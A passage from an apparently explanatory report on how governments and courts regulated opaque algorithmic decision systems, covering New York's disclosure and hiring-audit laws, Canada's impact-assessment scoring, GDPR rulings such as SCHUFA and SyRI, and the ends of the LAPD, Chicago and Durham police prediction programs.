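*Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019), by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, dismissed the recommendations as broad ideas that nobody had needed a task force to produce. The NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group, told the council that New Yorkers had learned little about how the city used these systems. AI Now had prepared its own account, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), before the official one appeared. It explained that the title referred to the city's process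 as well as its software.

De Blasio partly acted on the main recommendation. He announced a new post, the algorithms management and policy officer, along with the report, according to StateScoop's *New York City releases algorithm task force report*. The post lapsed in 2022, when his successor reorganised the city's technology offices.

The more lasting result was Local Law 35 of 2022, which the council passed in December 2021. It requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, including each tool's purpose, the kind of data it uses and any vendor involved. BetaNYC (2021), a civic technology group, notes that the bill exempts calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, which resolves the problem that had held up the task force for months. In 2023 the state comptroller still found that the city had no effective framework for governing AI.

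Four years after Vacca asked for source code, New Yorkers got an annual list. Such disclosure is the weakest kind of constraint. None of these measures required an agency to stop using an algorithm, or even to test one.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada avoided New York's argument about spreadsheets because its rule depends on the kind of decision, not the technology used. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019. It applies when a federal department uses any system, tool or statistical model to make an administrative decision about someone, or an assessment related to one. An administrative decision is one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa. The directive covers a points formula that helps an official decide, just as it would cover a neural network.

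Before the system goes live, the department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment. It works as follows.

1. Staff answer risk questions about the project, the algorithm, the decision, its likely impact and the data. The points for their answers add up to the raw impact score.
2. They answer a second set of questions about safeguards, such as audit trails and consultation, which gives a mitigation score.
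3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, they deduct 15% from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. They divide the result by the maximum raw score. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III and anything higher Level IV.

Staff do this once at the design stage and again before launch, and they must update the assessment if the system changes.

One published example is Public Works and Government Services Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for a prototype AI assistant. Phoenix, the federal payroll system, had left thousands of public servants with pay problems. The assistant looked up rules and suggested next steps for the staff clearing the backlog. The maximum scores below come from an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

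| Risk area | Points scored | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 8 | 27 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 0 | 7 |
| Impact | 15 | 42 |
| Data | 31 | 44 |
| **Raw impact score** | **54** | **126** |

The safeguards earned 37 of 46 points, just above the 36.8 (80%) needed for a 15% deduction from the assistant's score of 54. The deduction left 45.9, which the department rounded to 46. That is about 36% of 126, so the assistant was Level II. Without the deduction it would have scored 43%, which is also Level II.

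More than half of the points came from the data, for things like drawing on several sources and connecting to other computer systems. The algorithm added no points, because the department answered that it would be neither a trade secret nor hard to explain. The worst possible answers to both questions would have added at most 6 points, raising the raw score to 60. That is 48%, or 40% (51 points) after the discount, so a completely secret and inexplicable version of the assistant would still have been Level II either way.

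The current edition of the tool, dated May 2026, gives opacity somewhat more weight. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now asks nine questions about the algorithm, worth 15 of 169 points, or about 9% of the total, up from 5%. But in both editions, the Secretariat tells staff who don't know an answer to "select the lowest score option". On a risk question, a department that doesn't know how its supplier's model works can therefore get a lower score than one that knows and admits the problem.

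### What each level requires

The score determines what the department has to do next. These are the main requirements in the 2023 text of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts consulted | None | One | One | Two |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
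| Explanation | General, for common results | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Final decision | Can be automatic | Can be automatic | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with checks |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal is an alternative to the expert requirement. Levels II to IV also require an analysis of how the system affects people of different genders and identities.

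The explanation requirement restricts black boxes much more than the score does. From Level II upwards, a department that refuses someone a benefit must tell them the principal factors behind the decision. If a neural network makes the decision and nobody can say what those factors were, the department can't comply. The directive also requires the government to keep the right to inspect and test any proprietary software a department buys, and to bring in outside auditors.

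The 15% discount can move a system near a boundary down a level. Under the current scoring, a raw score of 140 out of 169 is 83%, which is Level IV and needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. The discount lowers the score to 119, or 70%, which is Level III, so the department's own deputy head can approve the system.

### How many assessments departments published

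Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that they had filed only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The defence department had skipped an assessment it should have done. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18 assessments. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

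It is hard to say whether 22 is a good number, because nobody has published how many systems needed an assessment. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies in a federal AI register launched in November 2025. But 86% of them were for internal use, and many do things like translate or search documents, which involve no administrative decision, so dividing 22 by 409 would make departments look worse than they are. Das and colleagues criticize the register for offering "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can find out that a system exists but not how to challenge it.

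IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written answer to a parliamentary question, reported that nobody had found the immigration department in breach of the directive and that the department had earned a perfect score in the government's latest management review. Treasury Board officials seem to have been less sure that other departments were complying. In autumn 2024, five years into the mandatory scheme, the slides in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* were still only proposing that departments file compliance reports and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary.

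The directive has fared better than New York's first effort. The government revised it in 2025 and, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI rules, gave existing systems until 24 June 2026 to comply. Departments are still publishing assessments. But the directive binds only federal institutions, so it doesn't cover provincial hospitals or city police forces, where most of the systems in the original warnings would be.

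The directive's list of references contains only laws and other government policies, and the guide to the questionnaire credits "best practices" and consultation. But in April 2018 AI Now had published a proposal for public agencies called "algorithmic impact assessments", and a year later Canada had a rule with the same name and much the same purpose. That makes some influence plausible, but the evidence is weak, because environmental and privacy impact assessments had been around for decades and anyone could have borrowed the idea from them.

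### Idaho and trade secrets

Idaho's 2019 law is about a page long and limits secrecy more than anything New York or Canada adopted. It covers pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released before trial. The builder's documents, data and records, including those used to validate the tool, must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. If the court considered a defendant's score in a criminal case, a party to the case can review all the calculations and data behind it. Builders and users of a tool cannot claim trade secrecy to withhold the builder's materials from a criminal or civil case.

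If the Idaho law had applied in Broward County, it would have settled whether ProPublica could see Northpointe's calculations. It would not have helped Eric Loomis, because it covers only the pretrial stage and his COMPAS scores came up at sentencing.

The bill originally also required builders to show that their tools were free of bias, but legislators removed that requirement. It would have been hard to meet, because Chouldechova had proved that some measures of fairness conflict with each other. The version they passed lets people look for bias but sets no limit on how much is allowed.

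The statute cites no research. In comments urging New York's task force to consider similar laws, the AI Now Institute (2019) described it as a response to concerns about bias in pretrial scores, which is how ProPublica had framed the issue. This fits the claim that the warning mattered, but a hearing record naming ProPublica's investigation would be much stronger evidence. There is also little evidence of how often, if ever, lawyers ask to inspect the scores, because the law created no register of tools and didn't require anyone to count requests.

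### Europe's older rule

Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) points out that the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive already regulated some automated decisions, long before the warnings discussed in this report. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which expanded those protections, was adopted in April 2016, a month before ProPublica's story, and took effect in May 2018. The warnings may have affected how people later read the regulation, but they can't explain why it contains these rights.

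Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds on them and, for these automated decisions, get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

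Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a particular decision, and recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding. Wachter and her colleagues read Article 15 as promising a general description of how a system works, which a company could give to every applicant in the same words. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that the information Article 15 requires is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. For example, someone refused a loan can do little to contest the refusal if they know only that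 the bank uses "statistical methods".

The regulation binds companies as well as governments, so unlike the other three rules, it might in principle apply to a news feed, but choosing which post to show someone will rarely count as a decision with a significant effect. The regulation doesn't cover police work on crime. A separate directive covers that work, with a similar limit on automated decisions but no right to information about the logic involved.

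### The SyRI judgment

The first big European case about a government black box was decided under a different law. It concerned SyRI, a Dutch system for finding possible welfare and tax fraud. The social affairs ministry could combine 17 categories of personal data, including work, benefits, debts and housing, and a risk model then flagged people who might be worth investigating. The government used SyRI in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones, and did not tell people they had been flagged. It refused to publish the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

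Dutch civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But they could not check what the system did, how it reached its results or whether it singled out people by income or migration background, and the law had no safeguard to make up for this. The court left open whether a SyRI flag was an automated decision under the GDPR.

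The SyRI ruling was the closest any decision in the period came to banning a system because it was a black box. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended. The judges drew on the Convention and a submission by the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, so the American studies of 2015 to 2017 were at most an indirect influence. Poor results may also explain why the government gave up so easily. In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. The government did not give up on combining data. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law on data sharing between public bodies and private partners that opponents call "Super SyRI".

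### What the EU court added

The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to leave a large loophole, since an organisation can have a person click "accept" at the end of the process. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice closed part of it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA, which kept its weights secret, argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be stuck, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and the agency, which did, hadn't formally decided anything.

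Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads the *SCHUFA* ruling as also settling an old argument about whether people must first object to these decisions. On this reading, Article 22 prohibits them in principle, unless an exception applies. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* relied on judges to describe how much weight they had given a score, whereas the test in *SCHUFA* is how much the score influenced the result.

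The dispute about explanations lasted until February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know why. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. ByteSize Legal Update's legal podcast *Automated decision making back in the spotlight* stresses that the explanation must also be concise and transparent, so a complicated formula is not enough. Telling the customer how the result would have changed if her data had been different may help more.

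The court let companies keep trade secrets, but a company that wants to protect one has to show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. This is close to the "qualified transparency" that Pasquale had proposed ten years earlier, though others had proposed it too.

The ruling mostly supported Selbst and Powles. It covers complexity as well as secrecy, because the company must explain the result in terms a person can follow. The court left companies to work out whether anyone can faithfully explain a very large model. SCHUFA may have decided to avoid that problem. In 2025 it announced a new score based on 12 criteria, with points that people can add up themselves, a return to scoring simple enough to do on an index card. However, commercial and public pressure on SCHUFA had been building for years before the ruling.

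### New York's hiring audits

None of these rules made outside audits routine. New York City tried to do that in 2021 with Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. The law doesn't concern policing or medicine, but it's one of the few cases that show what happens when a law requires the kind of audit O'Neil and others had called for.

New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, a bill that became law, covers tools for assessing candidates that are derived from machine learning, statistical modelling and similar methods. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary online. Candidates must get at least ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and can reach $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts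 as a separate violation.

The audit's main number is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 90 of 200 men (45%) and 60 of 200 women (30%), the ratio for women is 30/45, or 0.67. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can post the 0.67 and keep using the tool.

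Enforcement began in July 2023. A few months later, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet that test, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide they don't. From outside, an employer that uses no software looks the same as one that uses it but has decided its recruiters are independent enough for the rules not to apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It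 is the same "solely" loophole, and no ruling like *SCHUFA* has narrowed it in New York.

Employers with poor audit results have an incentive not to publish them. An employer that publishes an audit showing a ratio of 0.67 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. If it publishes nothing, it risks a modest fine, and only if the city notices.

New York City mostly didn't enforce Local Law 144, its law on hiring software. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. That isn't surprising, because candidates who never get a notice can't know that software rejected them. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies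 and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and three-quarters never reached the department.

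## Predictive policing under audit, 2018 to 2021

Los Angeles had no law requiring outside audits of police software, but it got one because a campaign group asked. According to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published a critical report on the city's predictive policing in May 2018 and asked the police department's inspector general to investigate. On 24 July the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, held a special hearing at which the coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spoke. The commission ordered the review three weeks later. LAPD's *100 Day Report*, on Chief Michel Moore's first months in office, described the hearing as part of the department's own "critical analyses" of data-driven policing.

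### Points for chronic offenders

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) mainly examined Operation LASER, which selected places for extra patrols and people for extra attention. The program began in one of the department's 21 areas in 2011 and had reached 16 by 2018. The review sets out the points formula behind the program's list of "chronic offenders".

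| Factor | Original rule | Rule from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each gun incident in the past two years |
| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on record | 5 for each violent-crime arrest in the past two years |
| "Quality police contacts" | 1 for each in the past two years | 1 for each in the past two years |

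Under the 2017 rule, a gang member on probation with two recent arrests for violence, one of them involving a gun, and four police contacts would get 5 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 4 = 29 points. Whether he was listed depended on the totals of other people in his area, because each area, quiet or violent, listed the 12 people with the highest totals.

The formula scored only people whom analysts had already picked. LAPD's *Chronic Offenders* (2017), a checklist for staff, told analysts to read the day's arrests, incident reports and field interview cards (officers' notes on people they had stopped), choose someone who might be violent, and then add up the points. The people on the list were "not suspects but persons of interest". Patrol officers got a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and car.

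The points for police contacts could create a feedback loop. Guidance allowed officers to stop listed people, interview them and let them go. A recorded interview could add a point, which would help keep the person on the list. Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation had shown the same kind of loop with streets instead of people. Department staff told the inspector general that a contact counted only if it involved a gun, which would have weakened the loop, but they had no document that defined a "quality" contact. The written rules also didn't define a violent crime or a gang member, or explain what to do about an arrest that prosecutors had rejected.

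### What the inspector general could measure

The inspector general's staff visited eight areas and found that two did not use the points at all. Five took informal suggestions from officers, and three of those five areas calculated the points afterwards so that they could enter the people suggested in the database. Three areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes.

The database listed 637 people when the department suspended it in August 2018. It had 234 entries marked as active, but one was a duplicate, so they covered 233 people. Of the 637 people listed, 112 had no points.

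The best-known finding is that 44% of 255 people designated chronic offenders had no arrests or only one arrest for a violent crime. These were the people, active and inactive, whose records broke the points down by category. Courthouse News, in *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*, and other outlets applied the figure to the whole list. The inspector general's staff calculated the number of arrests by dividing the points for violence by five. The 2017 rule counted only the past two years, so some of these people may have had older arrests. The figure is still damaging for a program meant to find the most violent people in each area.

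Among the 233 active people, 53% were Hispanic and 31% were black. The shares among people arrested for violent crimes between 2012 and 2018 were similar, at 49% and 34%. This suggests the list added little bias. The coalition's complaint was that the arrests themselves were biased, and this comparison can't show whether they were.

The list may have affected policing less than either side assumed. Nearly 30% of the people in the database had no recorded follow-up, and officers trying to check on someone's parole or probation failed to find the person about 70% of the time. But for about half of the recorded activities, including most of the arrests, the Office of the Inspector General could not tell whether LASER had prompted them. Jamie Garcia, an organizer with the coalition, told MuckRock that the review ignored the harm to the people targeted.

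The place-based half of LASER had similar problems. Human analysts drew zones around clusters of gun crime, and the department used GPS to measure how long police cars spent in them. About half of the 138,498 hours recorded for 2018 came from cars that were out of service. Zones in three areas included police buildings, so cars parked there counted as patrols. Violent crime fell 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them. In six of the 13 areas the inspector general compared, the zones did no better than the surrounding streets.

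PredPol, a commercial program, marked boxes of 500 by 500 feet where it predicted car thefts and break-ins over the next 12 hours. One tracking system showed 3,877 hours of patrols in the boxes in the Devonshire area in 2018, while another showed 901. In the Harbor area, the same two systems showed 9 hours and 373. The inspector general gave up on comparing patrols and crime in detail. GPS data for January 2019 showed 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and the box with the most visits contained a police building. Across all boxes, 74% of visits lasted less than a minute, so most were probably officers driving through.

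An earlier trial in Los Angeles provided some evidence in PredPol's favour. Patrols that followed the software reduced expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from patrols that followed analysts' maps. Because the company's founders had helped run that trial, graduate students at UCLA, where one founder was a professor, urged the commission to disregard his research. The inspector general did not rule out a benefit, but found that the department's own data could not show one.

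### Why Los Angeles stopped

The campaigners' best evidence is the order of events. After the July hearing, the department told its areas to stop adding people to the database, and in August it suspended the chronic offender program. The inspector general did not report until March 2019, when the public first heard of the suspension. The department had planned to extend LASER to the last five areas in 2019, so it doesn't seem to have been about to drop the program. A lack of money might explain the suspension instead, since the department had spent all but about $400 of its $899,959 in federal grants by September 2018, but the planned expansion counts against that.

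Moore ended the bulletins in April 2019. He told the commission that their results did not justify continuing, given the criticism and the concern about whether the algorithm "truly was fair and unbiased" (MyNewsLA, 2019). Days later the department dropped the rest of LASER. *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) notes that commissioners had just questioned whether the programs worked. The department's spokesman told the newspaper that the data was "inconsistent" and that the department wanted to reassess it, but neither he nor Moore complained that the formula was hard to understand.

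The department kept using PredPol for another year. Moore said that losing it would put officers at a disadvantage. Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department could not pause the software while it rewrote its rules, but Moore did not agree to a pause. On 15 April 2020, the department ended its use of PredPol, effective immediately. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, it cited the pandemic, the city's financial crisis and a freeze on new contracts. Hamid Khan of the coalition said the real cause was "the community rising up".

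Moore blamed the budget, citing projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020), but a year earlier the inspector general had reported that the company was supplying PredPol for free. Both accounts could be true if the free period was ending and the department would have needed a new contract. The financial crisis was real. A week after the memo, LAPD (2020) wrote to the city council's budget committee about "one of the darkest economic times". But the department would have had a better case for paying for PredPol if it could prove that the software prevented car thefts, so the audit probably made the program easier to cut.

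### What Los Angeles did next

After the bulletins ended, officers were to rely more on descriptions of suspects in reported crimes and to watch people recently released from custody, according to Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit*. This was a real change for anyone who had been on the list, since officers now needed a crime report or a recent release as a starting point instead of a place among the top 12.

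Place-based policing changed much less. In the same April 2019 memo, Moore proposed looking for "micro" hot spots of about 500 by 500 feet, the size of a PredPol box. In April 2020 the department launched a strategy called Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing. In the official guide, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department*, Hackman, Medina and colleagues (2021) promised to give community trust as much weight as crime statistics in judging local commanders. The strategy also kept "location-based enforcement" and a network of centres that analyse crime data for each area.

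Campaigners called this LASER under a new name. Architecture of Surveillance's *Neighborhood Engagement Areas (NEAs)* quotes an internal police guide that defined the new target areas as neighbourhoods "experiencing crime and low community engagement". According to the headline of *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*, Bhuiyan's 2021 investigation for *The Guardian*, the new effort shared many of the old programs' flaws. The documents support the claim that the department still used crime data to choose where to send officers, but they don't show that it brought back a list of individuals ranked by points.

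### Chicago's list

Chicago's police department had been scoring people since 2012 to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the models with the help of federal grants. The first version of the Strategic Subject List used only two kinds of links to homicide victims, both based on arrests. A person had a first-degree link if police had arrested them together with someone who later became a homicide victim. They had a second-degree link if police had arrested them with someone who had been arrested with a future victim. The model counted these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. The scoring treated each extra link as raising the risk by more than the one before.

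In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list and left local commanders to decide what to do about them. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). The department refused to assign people to the list at random, so the researchers drew a comparison group from 17,754 people who were not on the list but had at least one link to a homicide victim.

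The average risk score was 269 for people on the list and 30 for people off it. To make the groups more comparable, the researchers estimated each person's probability *p* of being listed, given their age, arrests, links and other factors, and gave each unlisted person a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). An unlisted person with a 20% chance of being listed had a weight of 0.25, and one with a 75% chance had a weight of 3, so those who most resembled the people on the list counted most. Weighting raised the comparison group's average score to 209, and the researchers then adjusted for the remaining difference.

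People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. Citywide, there were 3.9 fewer homicides a month after the list began. But Saunders and colleagues found similar drops when they assumed the list had started in other months, which suggests that homicides were already falling.

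The study tested the program as the police ran it, not the accuracy of the model, so its results don't prove that the predictions were useless. Most districts did little with them beyond telling officers to contact the people named, and nobody mentioned the list in over two-thirds of the management presentations that the researchers watched. However, only 16% of the people killed in the following year had any link to an earlier homicide victim, so a model based solely on such links could not have identified the other 84%.

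By the time RAND published the study, the department said it was already using version 5. That version had more inputs, including age, arrests, gang affiliation and times the person had been shot, and neither the department nor RAND evaluated it. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the list had grown from 426 people to 399,412, equal to about 15% of the city's population, because the department now scored everyone arrested in the previous four years. This could include someone arrested once for speeding but excluded shooting victims with no arrests.

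The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Its data included people who had apparently committed crimes after they died. All officers could look up the scores. Senior staff assured the inspector general that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff did, and prosecutors sometimes received the scores. One commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, while the department's own figure was 16.3%.

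A score could also affect people who had never been convicted of a crime. The department used scores to help choose who received "custom notifications", which offered social services and warned recipients that they could face harsher charges if arrested again. After the scores ended, the department continued the notifications but chose recipients in other ways.

The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they planned to shut the models down, and did so on 1 November, a month after their federal grant ended. They had no plan to pay for the models without the grant. They also had no copy of the algorithm, which was still with the university. It was a black box to the police because they had not been given it, not because the mathematics was difficult. In 2017, Jeff Asher and Rob Arthur had reconstructed much of the formula in *The New York Times* from scores that the city published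 without names, and found that youth was the most important factor.

### HART and the cost of oversight

Durham Constabulary in north-east England used a model, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), that would have remained opaque even if the force had published everything about it. HART predicted whether someone in custody would commit a serious offence, a less serious offence or no offence within two years. People predicted to commit a less serious offence could qualify for Checkpoint, which let them avoid prosecution by completing a rehabilitation programme.

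HART was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of facts about a person, such as age and number of earlier offences, to reach a prediction. The program builds each tree from a different random sample of past cases and considers a random selection of facts at each branch, so the trees' predictions differ. HART had 509 trees, trained on about 104,000 custody records, and its forecast was the most common prediction among them. If 200 trees predicted a serious offence, 250 a less serious one and 59 none, HART classed the person as medium risk. Anyone can follow one tree, but the whole forest had more than 4.2 million decision points, according to a 2018 paper by Marion Oswald and colleagues, who included a Durham official and one of HART's developers.

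Durham police were fairly open about HART, and outsiders could criticize its inputs. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, objected to its use of postcodes and of marketing profiles that sorted neighbourhoods into types. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, saying that continuing to refine the model and meet ethical and legal oversight requirements took too many resources.

This reason involves both money and the warnings. If critics had not demanded close oversight of such tools, HART would have been cheaper to run, and the force might have kept it. However, any model trained on records from 2008 to 2012 would eventually need updating, even without criticism. Without a breakdown of Durham's costs, it is hard to say how much came from oversight.

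### The Santa Cruz ban

Santa Cruz, California, had been one of PredPol's first customers. In June 2020 its council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing and facial recognition, making it the first US city to ban predictive policing. The ordinance covers both buying and using the technology. It defines predictive policing by what the software does, so it bans simple, fully documented programs as well as secret or complex ones.

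The council can still make an exception by resolution, but only if it finds that the technology and its data are supported by peer-reviewed research, protect people's civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. PredPol's founders could have cited peer-reviewed papers for the first condition, but the last would be much harder to meet, since Lum had argued that any reasonable model trained on the same police records would repeat the pattern in those records.

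The ban came four weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, when protests made such a vote easier to win. But Santa Cruz's police chief, Andy Mills, had already suspended PredPol in 2017, so the ordinance scores well on the decision step of the five-step test and poorly on changed use. Its practical effect was to stop a later chief from resuming PredPol's use without a public vote.

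### Testing the explanations

The Floyd protests could not have caused the programs in Los Angeles and Chicago to end, because all three ended before George Floyd's murder on 25 May 2020. LASER ended in April 2019, Chicago's scores in November 2019, and Los Angeles's use of PredPol in April 2020. HART ended four months after the murder, but Durham police did not mention protest in their explanation.

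Model complexity explains little more. LASER's formula was simple addition, the first Chicago model counted two kinds of link, and PredPol's founders had published their method. Of the tools that police withdrew, only HART clearly fits the popular idea of a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow. Secrecy and missing records mattered more. Many people on the LASER list did not know they were on it, because only four of the eight areas that the Office of the Inspector General visited sent them letters. When the Office asked for the bulletins on 101 of those people, the department had none for 42.

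Poor records also help explain why nobody could show that the tools worked. To measure LASER's effect, an evaluator would need to know when each person joined and left the list, and what officers did in between. The database had a checkbox for "active" but no dates. With better records, the department might have learned years earlier whether LASER reduced shootings.

However, police did not always act on poor results. After RAND found no benefit, Chicago kept scoring people for three years, launching a new version in January 2019 and stopping only when the grant ended. The ACLU of Illinois argued that, given the criticism and the study, the department should never have used the scores. By contrast, Kent Police in England dropped PredPol in 2018 because it was hard to show that the forecasts had reduced crime.

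The campaigners' main charge was bias, and Moore acknowledged the concern, but neither inspector general tested for it conclusively. The Los Angeles inspector general used arrests as the comparison, and the Chicago advisory noted only that the racial breakdown of people with scores matched that of arrests. Neither comparison established whether police had arrested the right people.

The warnings of 2015 to 2017 are easiest to trace in Chicago, where the inspector general's staff interviewed Cathy O'Neil and named *Weapons of Math Destruction* in the advisory. A warning had therefore reached an official auditor, though the police announced the shutdown before the advisory came out. The Los Angeles review discusses two studies of PredPol by its founders and does not cite Lum and Isaac. The local campaign had much more influence there. It secured the hearing that led to the suspension of the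 LASER list, and the audit made it hard to bring the list back. Criticism is more likely to have made the difference in ending that list than in any of the other cases.

### How typical these cases are

Money was the stated or most immediate reason for ending three of these systems: PredPol in Los Angeles, Chicago's scores and HART. But when Redden and colleagues studied 61 cancelled or paused government systems, cost was not among the five most common factors. The most common was officials' doubts about effectiveness.

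Their study probably missed many tools that ended without publicity, for example when a grant was not renewed, which may explain part of the difference. It also gives every factor in a case the same weight. LASER would count once each under effectiveness, civil society criticism and fairness, and the count would not show that the hearing came first. Without the decisions against facial recognition, the study has only about 16 policing and law systems to compare with LASER or HART.

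In a 2024 study of 40 campaigns, Johnson and colleagues found six phases that campaigns often repeat or revisit: discovery of a harm, diagnosis of its cause, dissemination, dialogue with the owner, decision and "death", when the owner stops using the algorithm. Los Angeles fits these phases well up to the decision. The last phase is less clear, because the list of people ended but the police kept using data to pick hot spots.

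Their study is less useful for comparing the roles of criticism and budgets in ending a tool's use. They defined abandonment as a decision to stop because of an algorithm's actual or potential harms, so a tool dropped only for lack of money would not qualify. A researcher might exclude Chicago's list or include it because of the years of criticism, depending on whose account of the shutdown they believed.

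Critics played a part in 43% of the cancellations that Redden and colleagues studied, but a count of cancelled and paused systems isn't enough to establish whether criticism makes cancellation more likely. Researchers would also need to look at the tools that agencies kept. If critics had also objected to 43% of those, we couldn't use their objections to predict which systems would be cancelled. If they had objected to only 10%, criticism would seem to have a much stronger effect, although critics might simply be good at spotting tools that were already failing.

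## Clinical AI approved on performance, 2016 to 2021

Police in Los Angeles and Chicago could score people without any regulator checking that the scores worked. In US medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before companies can sell them, and some software counts as a device. In 2013 the FDA and its counterparts abroad defined stand-alone medical software as a type of device. Software companies feared broad new regulation and pressed Congress to limit it. Congress did so in December 2016, in section 3060 of the *21st Century Cures Act*, which removed five categories of software from the legal definition of a device. One category was clinical decision support software that met certain conditions.

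### When decision support can skip review

There are four criteria, and eHealth Initiative's *FDA Continues Implementation of 21st Century Cures Health IT Software Provisions* quotes the last three from the statute. In plainer words, exempt software must:

1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitor;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
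3. support health professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. enable those professionals to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

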